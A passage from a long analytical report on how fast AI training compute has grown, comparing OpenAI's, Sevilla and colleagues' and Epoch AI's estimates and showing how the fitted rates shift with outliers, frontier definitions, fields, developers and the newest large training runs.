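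Changing the threshold that separates large-scale from regular-scale models made little difference to the growth rates. Across the three thresholds in the paper, the doubling time was between 10.3 and 11.6 months for large-scale models and between 6.0 and 6.7 months for regular-scale models. These similar results do not show that the two groups are different in kind.

The better argument for a separate group is that its models cost a lot for single research projects. The paper cites rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*. Sevilla and colleagues thought companies had become willing to spend much more on a few flagship models than the earlier trend predicted. They also said that, without inside knowledge, it was hard to tell whether such projects were a new category or the upper end of the old one.

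They were also unsure whether growth among large-scale models was really slower, because with so few models the difference might have been noise. If it wasn't noise, they suggested that one cause might be the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when graphics chips in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the recommended price. Other possible causes were the difficulty of building large computing clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not disclosed.

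### Why the doubling time went from 3.4 to 5.7 months

Extrapolated over five years, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time multiplies compute by about 200,000, while the later estimate of 5.7 months multiplies it by about 1,500. Sevilla and colleagues warned that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure had assumed growth about twice as fast as it was.

To find the cause, Sevilla and colleagues split their data at AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from December 2017 that learned chess, Go and shogi. (Their text dates it to December 2018, but their table has the right year.) The first part covers nearly the same period as OpenAI's study.

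| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Fitted line, start to end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8–6.2 | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3–7.1 | 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9–6.8 | 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

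The first row covers the period OpenAI studied, with twice as many systems, and the doubling time is still only 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. OpenAI's small sample is therefore not the main reason its estimate differs from the others.

Compute doubled every 3.7 months in the first part of the period and every 4.5 months in the second, but the doubling time for the whole period (third row) is longer than either. This is because the first trend line ends at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, while the second begins at 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, 20 times lower (last column). A single line fitted to all the data includes that drop, so it rises more slowly than the two separate lines.

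The size of the effect can be checked from the midpoints of the two lines. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the first line is at 10<sup>18.5</sup> FLOP in May 2015, and the middle of the second is at 10<sup>21.35</sup> in January 2020. That is a rise of 2.85 orders of magnitude in 4.7 years:

2.85 / 4.7 ≈ 0.61 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.9 months.

If the second line had started where the first one ended, its midpoint would have been 1.3 orders of magnitude higher. The rise between the two midpoints would then have been 4.15 orders of magnitude, and the doubling time would have been 4.1 months, which is between the doubling times for the two parts. The pooled fit mostly follows the difference between the midpoints because release dates vary more between the two parts than within them.

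#### One slowing trend or two separate trends

Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings. In the first, training compute followed one trend, doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. If so, OpenAI's figure is correct for its period, and the longer study's figure averages a faster phase with a slower one.

In the second, large-scale models split off from the main trend in late 2015. OpenAI's series began with regular-scale models and ended with large-scale ones, so its training compute grew faster than the main trend. Compute for regular-scale models alone grew at a similar rate before and after 2017.

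The researchers preferred the second reading because it seemed to fit the period after 2017 better, since Lyzhov had found that the single fast trend did not continue, and because a sharp change in funding could explain the large-scale models.

The second reading accounts for part of the drop. Without the large-scale models, the first line ends at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and the second begins at 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, so the gap shrinks from a factor of 20 to a factor of five. The regular-scale models still have a longer doubling time overall (5.7 months) than in either the first part (4.5) or the second (4.2). Some of the remaining gap could come from a change in the sample, which has twice as many systems after 2017 as before and may include more small ones.

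The first reading has a similar problem, because a slowdown would make the trend less steep but would not lower it by a factor of 20. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since the interval for OpenAI's period, 2.8 to 6.2 months, includes the later estimate of 5.7. The data are good evidence that a doubling time of 3.4 months was too fast as a long-run rate for milestone systems, but it is much less clear from them whether two trends existed.

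### The updates from 2024 to 2026

By May 2024 Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, more than three times as many as the 2022 study had. Training compute for these models grew 4.1× a year. Epoch AI converted the 2022 result to 4.4× a year for comparison and concluded that the trend had held. It recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary for both notable and frontier models.

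Epoch AI's database page of September 2025 put growth at 4.4× a year since 2010. In early December 2026, the headline of Epoch AI's chart of notable models still gave 4.4×, but the results table underneath gave 4.7×, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.3× to 5.2×, from 428 models. The headline may be older than the table. The two rates imply doubling times only about a week apart, but 4.7× is the better figure to cite because it comes with a sample and an interval.

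| Analysis | Period | Systems | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transformative AI and Compute* | 2012 to mid-2021 | 45 | 3.8× | – | 6.2 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010 to February 2022 | 98 | 4.4× | 3.8–5.3× (95%) | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010 to May 2024 | 333 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× (90%) | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, newest | 2010 to September 2025 | 428 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2× (90%) | 5.4 months |

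The rise from 4.1× to 4.7× is not good evidence that growth has accelerated, because the two intervals overlap. Epoch AI's cost criterion for notable models, which probably dates from mid-2024, may also have made the trend line steeper.

The chart data behind the newest figure also end with Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2025, so the fit includes nothing from the following 14 months. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard leads with a more current figure, but for a different group, frontier language models, whose training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020.

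### What became of the three eras

OpenAI and Sevilla et al. both found that the growth of training compute changed around 2010. Epoch AI said again in 2024 that growth was markedly different before and after that year, and its headline growth rates for notable models all start in 2010.

Epoch AI no longer treats the Large-Scale Era as a separate trend. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues had already called the three eras one of their "more speculative contributions". Two years later, Epoch AI stopped using the 0.76 rule to identify large-scale models and used the top ten models by compute instead. Under the old rule, the larger dataset gave growth of 3.7× a year for large-scale models from 2010 to May 2024, close to the 4.1× for all notable models. The 2022 study had found only 2.3× a year for large-scale models from 2016 to 2022. The two figures are not directly comparable because the periods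 differ, but the later one gives little reason to treat large models as a separate, slower trend.

Epoch AI now uses "large-scale model" in a different sense on its database page, for any model trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, whatever its release date.

Revised estimates have also weakened the original evidence. Epoch AI once described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Its newest chart data put them at 3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> and 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, lower by factors of at least 290 and 150. AlphaGo Fan, the late-2015 version that opened the Large-Scale Era, is now estimated at 3.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, only about a quarter more than SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014.

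The most likely reason for the lower figures is that Epoch AI no longer counts the games that the programs played against themselves. Its guide to the database's fields allows compute to be calculated from "backpropagation gradient updates", the steps in which a model learns. Leaving out the games would reduce AlphaGo Zero's total more than 500-fold. However, the chart's notes do not explain the change.

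On the new figures, the two earliest results look very different. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, compute grew about 1,400-fold instead of 300,000-fold, doubling every 5.8 months. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, it grew about 480-fold instead of 1.5-fold, doubling every 3.5 months. On these figures, compute would have grown more slowly in the period OpenAI measured than in the period after it, which had looked like a stall.

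That comparison understates both the early growth and the later slowdown, because the largest system before 2018 in the revised data is Google's translation system of September 2016, at 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, rather than AlphaGo Zero. Compute doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to the translation system, and every 7.9 months from there to GPT-3. The revised data therefore show growth close to OpenAI's fast rate followed by a slowdown, but not the near-standstill of 2018 to 2021. The translation system's figure is uncertain, however, because OpenAI extrapolated its nearly identical 2018 total from a research version of the system.

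## How the growth rate changes with the systems included

Published growth rates for training compute range from about 2× to nearly 11× a year. Most come from applying the same kind of fit to successive versions of Epoch AI's database, so they differ mainly because the analysts included different models. Readers can judge a quoted rate by changing one choice at a time and seeing how much the rate changes.

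### Remove the outliers and put them back

The 2022 study identified outliers by their Z-score, which compares a model with others from about the same time:

*z* = (log compute of the model − average log compute of its contemporaries) / standard deviation.

Sevilla and colleagues excluded models whose training compute was more than 2 standard deviations below that of a typical model from the same period, on a log scale, and classed those more than 0.76 standard deviations above it as large-scale. If the standard deviation is about 1.8 orders of magnitude, as it was in Epoch AI's 2024 data, the cut-off for exclusion is about 1/4,000 of the typical model's compute and the cut-off for large-scale models is about 23 times it.

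Models count as contemporaries in the paper's text if they were published within 1.5 years of each other, but the limit is two years in its table of definitions. The text also lists five excluded models, while a chart shows seven.

Very small models have little effect on the fitted growth rate when the sample is large. Epoch AI's newest fit includes very small models such as Swift (robotics) and PeptideBERT (biology), both from August 2023. Each used about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, some 400 million times less than GPT-4. Removing both would raise the fitted rate of 4.7× a year by about 2 per cent, because the sample has 428 models.

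Moving the upper cut-off has a larger effect, though still a modest one. The table gives the results for 2016 to 2022.

| Cut-off | Large-scale models | Doubling time | Regular-scale models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 63 | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 57 | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 51 | 6.7 months |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.76 to 0.54 moves 12 models from the regular-scale group to the large-scale group, and growth slows in both. These models were among the largest regular-scale models and are among the smallest large-scale ones. The fitted lines suggest that most of them were released late in the period, because the end of each line falls by about half while the start moves less or not at all. The doubling time changes little compared with its uncertainty. At a cut-off of 0.76, the 95 per cent interval for large-scale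 models runs from 7.6 to 21.9 months.

A trend in record-setting models is much more sensitive to outliers. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, the 2022 paper gives different doubling times in its text and table. Without them, the doubling time is 7.5 months, but the table gives an upper limit of 7.1 months, which is impossible because it is below the estimate. The slope interval in the same row implies an upper limit of about a year. The paper's claim that records grew equally fast before and after September 2015 holds only without the two AlphaGo models.

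### Change the definition of the frontier

On the same 2024 data, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 3.7× a year for large models under the old 0.76 rule (90 per cent interval 3.4× to 4.0×) and 5.3× a year for models in the running top ten. Over ten years, the faster rate would multiply compute by more than 30 times as much as the slower one.

The 0.76 rule selects roughly the same share of models in every period, so its growth rate should be close to the 4.1× rate for all notable models. The top-ten rule becomes stricter as more models come out, because it compares each new model with every earlier one. In the newest chart data, which start in 2010, 5 of the 10 models from 2013 were in the top ten when they came out, compared with 16 of the 62 from 2021.

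This extra strictness could explain most of the gap between 4.1× and 5.3×. In a normal distribution, the average of the top quarter is about half a standard deviation above the average of the top half. With a standard deviation of 1.8 orders of magnitude, that difference is about 0.85 orders of magnitude. Spread over the eight years from 2013 to 2021, it adds about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, which would raise growth from 4.1× to about 5.2×. The top-ten rate is still correct for the top models, but it overstates how fast a developer at a fixed rank within the field increased its compute.

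Changing the number of models in the running top group barely affects the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI tried every size from 5 to 20 and found growth between 5.15× and 5.44× a year. The database page later switched from a top ten to a top five, which should therefore have little effect on the long-run rate.

### Allow for a slowdown at the frontier

Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, so a single rate since 2010 does not describe it well. When Epoch AI allowed the slope of the fitted line for the top ten to change, the BIC improved by 38 points, or by 21 without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The line with a changing slope did better than the straight line in every resample. The evidence for a change is much stronger at the frontier than among notable models as a whole, where no alternative to a straight line was robustly better.

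The growth rate after the slowdown depends on the two AlphaGo models and on whether the line may jump as well as bend.

| Frontier growth after the break in 2018 | Line with a bend | Line with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 3.3× (2.8–4.1×) | 4.4× (3.7–5.3×) |
| Without them | 4.2× (3.6–4.9×) | 4.8× (3.8–6.0×) |

Both AlphaGo models came out just before the break, and Epoch AI's estimates at the time put them far above the rest. The two halves of a bent line have to meet, so these points pull the line up at the break, which makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. The later growth rate is 3.3× with the AlphaGo models and 4.2× without them. If both lines reach the same level in May 2024, the models raised the line at the start of 2018 by a factor of about four. They have less influence on a line with a jump, because it can start again at a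 lower level after the break. They hardly affect a single straight line, which gives 5.3× with or without them.

Epoch AI preferred the 4.2× figure. It considered the AlphaGo models unrepresentative because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Its newest chart data has lower compute estimates for these models, so whether to include them matters less. AlphaGo Zero now ranks fifth among the models released up to that date, and AlphaGo Master ranks tenth.

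The slowdown does not depend on the old AlphaGo figures. In the newest data, the record for training compute grew 7.0× a year from September 2010 to Google's translation system in September 2016, and 3.6× a year from then until Grok 4 in July 2025. These rates are rough because they use only the first and last record in each period, but the difference between them is large.

In a separate analysis of the causes of growth, Epoch AI also found growth of 4.2× a year for frontier models since 2018, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. Using the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10 made no statistically significant difference, and starting in 2017 or 2019 gave very similar results. The 4.2× rate is therefore fairly robust for these years, although the two analyses share most of their data.

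#### Lohn's earlier finding

Lohn's 2023 test also favoured a bend. It defined the frontier differently, counting any model that used at least 10 per cent as much compute as the previous record holder. The straight line had a one in 50 million chance of being the better description under the Akaike information criterion, another statistical measure.

That probability overstates the evidence, because Lohn's rule is very sensitive to a single large model. Epoch AI then estimated that AlphaGo Zero used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so a new model needed more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to qualify. In the newest data, no model reached that level until September 2019, so the rule would have excluded every model for nearly two years. Epoch AI's top ten is less sensitive to single models, and its agreement with Lohn is better evidence than Lohn's test alone.

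Lohn thought diminishing returns had probably caused the slowdown. For one set of programming problems, raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million would have increased the success rate from about 64 to 74 per cent. Lohn noted that the gap between successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. The finding that growth was slower than in the 2010s has held up, but the suggestion that companies were becoming reluctant to spend more looks weaker. The record for training compute rose tenfold between Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and Grok 4, or 4.3× a year.

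#### Was the early growth a catch-up?

Epoch AI suggested that early deep-learning experiments used far less computing power than was already available, which it called a "compute overhang". Once developers saw that larger models worked better, they could increase training compute quickly by using more of the existing chips. Beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, so growth slowed.

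The explanation is plausible and fits OpenAI's account of projects moving from a few graphics chips to hundreds, but the timing fits only loosely. Epoch AI's best estimate for the break is January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. In the newest data, the first model above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP came out in September 2019, so growth may have slowed before developers reached the supposed limit. Epoch AI said it was not confident in the explanation.

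If the catch-up account is right, the growth rate before 2018 is a poor guide to later growth, because developers could use up the spare capacity only once.

### Move the start and end dates

If the data end in June 2020, just after GPT-3, the growth rate for notable models falls from 4.1× to 3.2× a year, while the rate for frontier models rises from 5.3× to 6.9× (5.9× to 8.0×). The rates move in opposite directions because training compute grew faster for frontier models than for the typical notable model until 2020, after which the typical model partly caught up.

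Growth was uneven in the newest chart data. The geometric mean of training compute for notable models was about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in 2016 and only 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> in 2018, partly because the sample for those years includes many small language models from universities. By 2021 it had reached 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The mean therefore grew about 13× a year from 2018 to 2021, after no growth from 2016 to 2018.

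A forecast would also have depended on the period used to estimate the growth rate. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 3.2× a year gives 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the largest model of December 2023, while 6.9× a year gives 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the first forecast would have been too low by a factor of about three and the second too high by a factor of about five.

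In the 2022 data, splitting the period at 2016 has a smaller effect. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.3 months (interval 3.9–8.5) for the 20 systems before the split and 6.7 months (4.9–10.0) for the 79 after it, or growth of 4.8× and 3.5× a year. The intervals overlap so much that the difference is not evidence of a change in the growth rate.

### Separate the fields

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted separate trends by field for 2009 to 2022. Compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision (5.1–7.4), every 4.8 months in language (4.1–6.2) and every 6.8 months in a mixed group that included speech, driving and robotics (5.8–8.2). They considered these rates similar to the overall trend, and the overlapping intervals support that.

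For games, the estimated doubling time was 4.5 months, with an interval from −4.1 to 35.5. As growth slows to zero, the doubling time rises towards infinity, and it becomes negative when compute falls, so an interval in months that includes zero growth doesn't make sense. In orders of magnitude a year, the interval is about 0 to 1.1, or from no growth to nearly 13× a year. The 13 systems range from modest academic projects to AlphaGo Zero, and different games may be separate fields, according to the paper.

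Training compute appears to have grown much faster for language models in the 2024 study. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5× a year (7.4× to 12.2×) from June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, to May 2024. It chose that start date because it had only 21 compute estimates for earlier language models and because the transformer was a landmark.

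That start date also makes the trend start very low. In the newest data, the nine notable language models from June to December 2017 had a geometric mean training compute of about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Google's translation system had used about 25,000 times as much, but the fit excludes it because it came out nine months before the start date. No language model in the data used more compute than Google's system until Facebook's RoBERTa in July 2019. The 9.5× rate therefore largely reflects the growth of language projects from small to large.

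The ten largest language models show the change more clearly. A single line through them gives growth of 10× a year, but a line that bends in mid-2020 fits better and gives 5.0× a year afterwards (3.1× to 7.3×). By then GPT-3's training compute was close to that of the largest AI systems of any kind, so language models could no longer grow by catching up. A line with a jump gives 6.7× a year for the later period, and Epoch AI accepted that growth of up to 7× a year was consistent with the evidence.

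More recent data favour the lower rate. Epoch AI's dashboard gives a growth rate of 5× a year since 2020 for the top five language models, and its summary of findings gives a 90 per cent interval of 4× to 6×. A claim that training compute for language models grows tenfold a year is therefore out of date for the largest models.

Flexible fits can also produce meaningless growth rates for a single field. A fit to all notable language models that includes a jump in November 2022 gives growth of 71× a year after that date. The interval around that estimate runs from 4× to nearly 10,000×, and a straight line has a better BIC.

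### Separate the developers

Epoch AI found that the training compute of top models grew at similar rates at three large developers. OpenAI's grew 5.3× a year from August 2017 (2.5× to 10.2×), Google DeepMind's 4.9× from July 2012 (3.8× to 6.1×) and Meta's 7.1× from July 2015 (4.8× to 10.1×). The periods differ and the intervals overlap, so Meta's was not necessarily growing fastest. The growth within each company suggests that the entry of new companies with bigger budgets does not fully explain the frontier trend.

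One early model can greatly change a company's growth rate. Epoch AI left a 2014 image network out of OpenAI's series because the network's paper was mainly about a training algorithm, Adam, and came out before OpenAI officially existed. The network used 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, about a millionth of what OpenAI used for the model it built in August 2017 to play the video game *Dota 2*. Starting the series with it would have made OpenAI's growth look much faster.

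For Google DeepMind, the shape of the fitted line matters more. A line with a bend and a line with a jump both score better on the BIC than a straight line. After January 2018, the bend gives growth of 3.5× a year and the jump gives 5.2×, so only the bend implies a slowdown. Neither predicted models left out of the fit better than the straight line did, and Epoch AI kept the straight line.

Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone grew 10.9× a year, twice the rate for all its top models. The 10.9× figure is misleading, as the individual steps between GPT models show.

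| Step | Increase in compute | Time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 110× | 8 months | 720× |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 160× | 15 months | 53× |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68× | 34 months | 4.5× |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 10× | 23 months | 3.2× |

OpenAI trained GPT-1 with about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, when the largest models used several hundred times as much. The increases from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mainly brought the series up to the frontier. From GPT-3 onwards, the series' training compute grew at about the frontier's pace or more slowly, and it fell with GPT-5, as Transformer noted. The growth rate of the GPT series is therefore a poor basis for predicting the training compute of OpenAI's next model, and an even worse one for predicting that of other developers' models.

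### Enlarge the sample

Sevilla and colleagues expected that adding more low-compute papers to their dataset would lower the trend line and shorten the doubling time for recent years, while a larger share of big, recent models would lengthen the doubling time. Newer data make it possible to test these expectations.

In Epoch AI's 2024 study, which had three times as many compute estimates, the doubling time was slightly longer. However, the new data also covered two more years, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of including more systems.

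The newest chart data allow a better comparison with the original study because they include about 250 notable models released in the same period, from 2010 to February 2022. A line fitted to their training compute gives growth of about 3.7× a year, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 3.2× to 4.3×. At that rate, compute doubles every 6.4 months, compared with 5.6 months in the original study.

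The first prediction was right. The new line is lower than the 2022 line by a factor of about two in 2010 and more than ten in early 2022. This unequal drop also explains why the second prediction failed. Many of the added models are both small and recent, so they lower the end of the line more than the start. The researchers had expected easier access to recent obscure papers to matter mainly for the trend before 2010, but it seems to have affected the later period too. The lower AlphaGo estimates also lower the new line, but they barely change its slope because those models are close to the average date.

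The third prediction also looks wrong, because adding large, recent models shortened the doubling time. Moving the end date of the newest data from February 2022 to September 2025 adds many large commercial models and raises the fitted rate from about 3.7× to 4.7×. Part of the rise may be a real acceleration, and part may come from Epoch AI's practice of counting expensive models as notable.

The researchers believed that large models grow more slowly than the rest, but this depends on how "large" is defined. Under the 0.76 rule, large models still grow slightly more slowly in the 2024 data (3.7× against 4.1×). The running top ten did not grow more slowly over the whole period since 2010. The researchers also predicted that a larger sample would slightly lengthen the doubling time before 2010, which remains untested because the 2024 study gives no new rate for those years.

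The test is limited because Epoch AI changed its notability criteria as well as adding models, and the intervals for the old and new rates overlap. But the comparison shows that the close match between the 2022 estimate of 4.4× and later headline rates is partly a coincidence. In the newest data, growth was slower than 4.4× up to 2022, and the models added since then have raised the average.

### Look for an outside analysis

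Nobody outside Epoch AI appears to have published a new fit of the compute trend in notable models in 2025 or 2026. Kumar and Manning's 2025 study comes closest, but it gives the growth rate of all the models' combined compute rather than that of a typical model.

*AI Sovereignty* uses Epoch AI's data to chart the number of models and their maximum, minimum and average training compute for each year, but does not fit a trend. It also reports that training requirements have grown 2.4× to 3.0× a year since 2016, doubling every eight to nine months, based on increases in hardware acquisition. This range is close to the growth in training costs that Cottier and colleagues found, so it probably describes spending, which rises more slowly than compute. It should not count as evidence against a six-month doubling time.

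Lohn, Kumar and Manning, and *AI Sovereignty* all rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates. Their work can test how Epoch AI selects and fits the data, but any error in the estimates would affect all of them. A fully independent check would require re-estimating the compute of a few hundred models from the original papers.

### The rates in common units

The table's second column gives the version of the data. Intervals are 95 per cent for the 2022 data and 90 per cent for the rest, although Epoch AI labels a few of the 2024 intervals as 80 per cent in some places.

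| Systems | Data | Period | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2024 | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× | 5.9 months |
| All notable models | 2024 | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2× | 2.7–3.8× | 7.2 months |
| All notable models | Newest | 2010 to February 2022 | 3.7× | 3.2–4.3× | 6.4 months |
| All notable models | Newest | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2× | 5.4 months |
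| Large-scale, cut-off 0.76 | 2022 | 2016 to 2022 | 2.2× | 1.5–3.0× | 10.3 months |
| Large-scale, cut-off 0.54 | 2022 | 2016 to 2022 | 2.0× | 1.5–2.7× | 11.6 months |
| Large-scale, cut-off 0.76 | 2024 | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7× | 3.4–4.0× | 6.4 months |
| Frontier, top ten | 2024 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× | 5.0 months |
| Frontier, top ten | 2024 | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9× | 5.9–8.0× | 4.3 months |
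| Frontier since the bend, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2024 | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× | 5.8 months |
| Frontier since the bend, with them | 2024 | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× | 6.9 months |
| Record-setting models | 2022 | 2016 to 2022 | 2.7× | 1.5–37× | 8.5 months |
| Vision | 2022 | 2009 to 2022 | 4.0× | 3.1–5.1× | 6.0 months |
| Language | 2022 | 2009 to 2022 | 5.7× | 3.8–7.6× | 4.8 months |
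| Games | 2022 | 2009 to 2022 | 6.3× | 1–13× | 4.5 months |
| Notable language models | 2024 | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× | 3.7 months |
| Language, top ten | 2024 | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× | 5.2 months |
| Language, top five | 2026 | Since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's top models | 2024 | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2× | 5.0 months |
| Google DeepMind's top models | 2024 | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1× | 5.2 months |
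| Meta's top models | 2024 | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1× | 4.2 months |
| Flagship GPT models only | 2024 | Five models | 10.9× | 4.0–62.6× | 3.5 months |

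## Measuring the largest models since 2023

Estimates of frontier growth since 2023 depend on a few very large models, and the companies behind most of them no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or hardware details. The highest known estimate of training compute rose about 5× a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, then only doubled over the next 19 months. Frontier growth probably slowed in 2025, but the estimates are too incomplete to show by how much.

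### Who still publishes enough to check

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. It graded nine of its compute estimates "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and ten "speculative". The nine high-precision estimates were for the best-documented models, which came from Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection AI and three Chinese developers. None came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although those three companies had trained 19 of the 33.

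Eight of the 19 models, all from OpenAI or Google, had no compute figure. They included the reasoning model o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video generators Sora and Veo. Epoch AI listed the video generators because their output looked better than that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, and because their developers had more computing resources. Such comparisons can suggest whether a model is above or below a threshold, but they don't give a value to plot on a trend line.

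Even where a figure exists, it may rest on several guesses. For Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, Epoch AI started from an estimate of roughly 1 to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reasoned that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of that model and that Opus 4 is larger than the Sonnet models. It therefore put Opus 4 between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and listed 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Each step is reasonable, but the starting estimate comes from benchmark scores and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive about cost.

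The gap has not closed since. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that about half of Epoch AI's 1,102 notable models had no compute figure, and that many of those without one were among the newest leading models. The most recent part of the trend therefore mainly describes developers who disclose something or whose clusters outsiders can observe. xAI is probably overrepresented because its owner talks publicly about its chips.

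Post-training makes the compute of the newest models even harder to estimate. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes fine-tuning in training compute, so a reasoning model's total should cover its reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Outsiders can sometimes estimate pre-training compute from a model's size and data, but they rarely know how much reinforcement learning a company did. Reinforcement learning added little to the totals for GPT-4's generation, so estimates for recent models are more likely to be too low.

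### The record from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table lists the models that raised the highest known estimate.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | Epoch AI's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Low-precision |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | High-precision |
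| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | – |

The graded list predates the last two models. A summary of Epoch AI's findings, which links to polling data from July 2026, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. By early December, the largest in the database was GPT-6 Astra, at about 940 septillion operations according to Our World in Data.

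If the record had kept growing 5× a year after Grok 4, it would have reached

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 5<sup>14/12</sup> ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

by September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's estimate is less than a third of that. Measured from Grok 3, the shortfall is larger. The same growth rate would have given 5.9 × 10<sup>27</sup>, because Grok 4 used hardly more compute than Grok 3.

The record for training compute grew only 1.7× a year from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, but this rate is very unreliable because it rests on two points 14 months apart. Even for its best-documented entries, Epoch AI's estimates have a margin of error of a factor of three. If GPT-6 Astra used three times as much compute as estimated, growth was 4.4× a year. If it used a third as much, it did not set a new record.

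The record has also stalled before. No model on Epoch AI's list exceeded Gemini 1.0 Ultra for 14 months. Grok 3 then raised the record ninefold, to almost exactly where growth of 5× a year from GPT-4 would have put it. The slow stretch since Grok 3 has lasted longer, but one large training run could also end it.

None of this has much effect on the long-run growth rate. Our World in Data puts growth in training compute for notable models at roughly 4.3× a year since 2010, close to Epoch AI's earlier figures. The last 18 months have little influence on a line fitted to 16 years of data, particularly when many of the relevant models are missing.

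### Slower growth or missing runs

If the largest known training run falls below the trend, developers may have scaled up more slowly, or they may have trained larger models that outsiders could not measure. There is some evidence for each explanation.

Evidence from outside the database also supports a real slowdown. In 2025 the companies were short of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of that year, according to Transformer. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, so OpenAI would have had to use around half its chips for three months. It also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Josh You thought such a run "would be pretty irresponsible" and didn't expect anyone to complete a new pre-training run of that size until 2027. Some people believed that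 xAI had already reached that scale, but Transformer considered the claim dubious because other estimates were closer to 10<sup>26</sup>.

GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute of 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is just under the threshold in You's forecast, and some of it may be post-training compute. His forecast has therefore held so far, but the margin is far smaller than the error in the estimate.

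The database is weakest among the largest models, where the missing runs would be. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's absence could mean that its runs are smaller or that there are no estimates for its newest models.

Outsiders can also ask how large a run was possible. Suppose a leading company set aside 200,000 H100 chips for three months and trained in 8-bit arithmetic, at about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per chip, with a utilisation of 40 per cent:

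200,000 × (92 × 86,400) × (2 × 10<sup>15</sup>) × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

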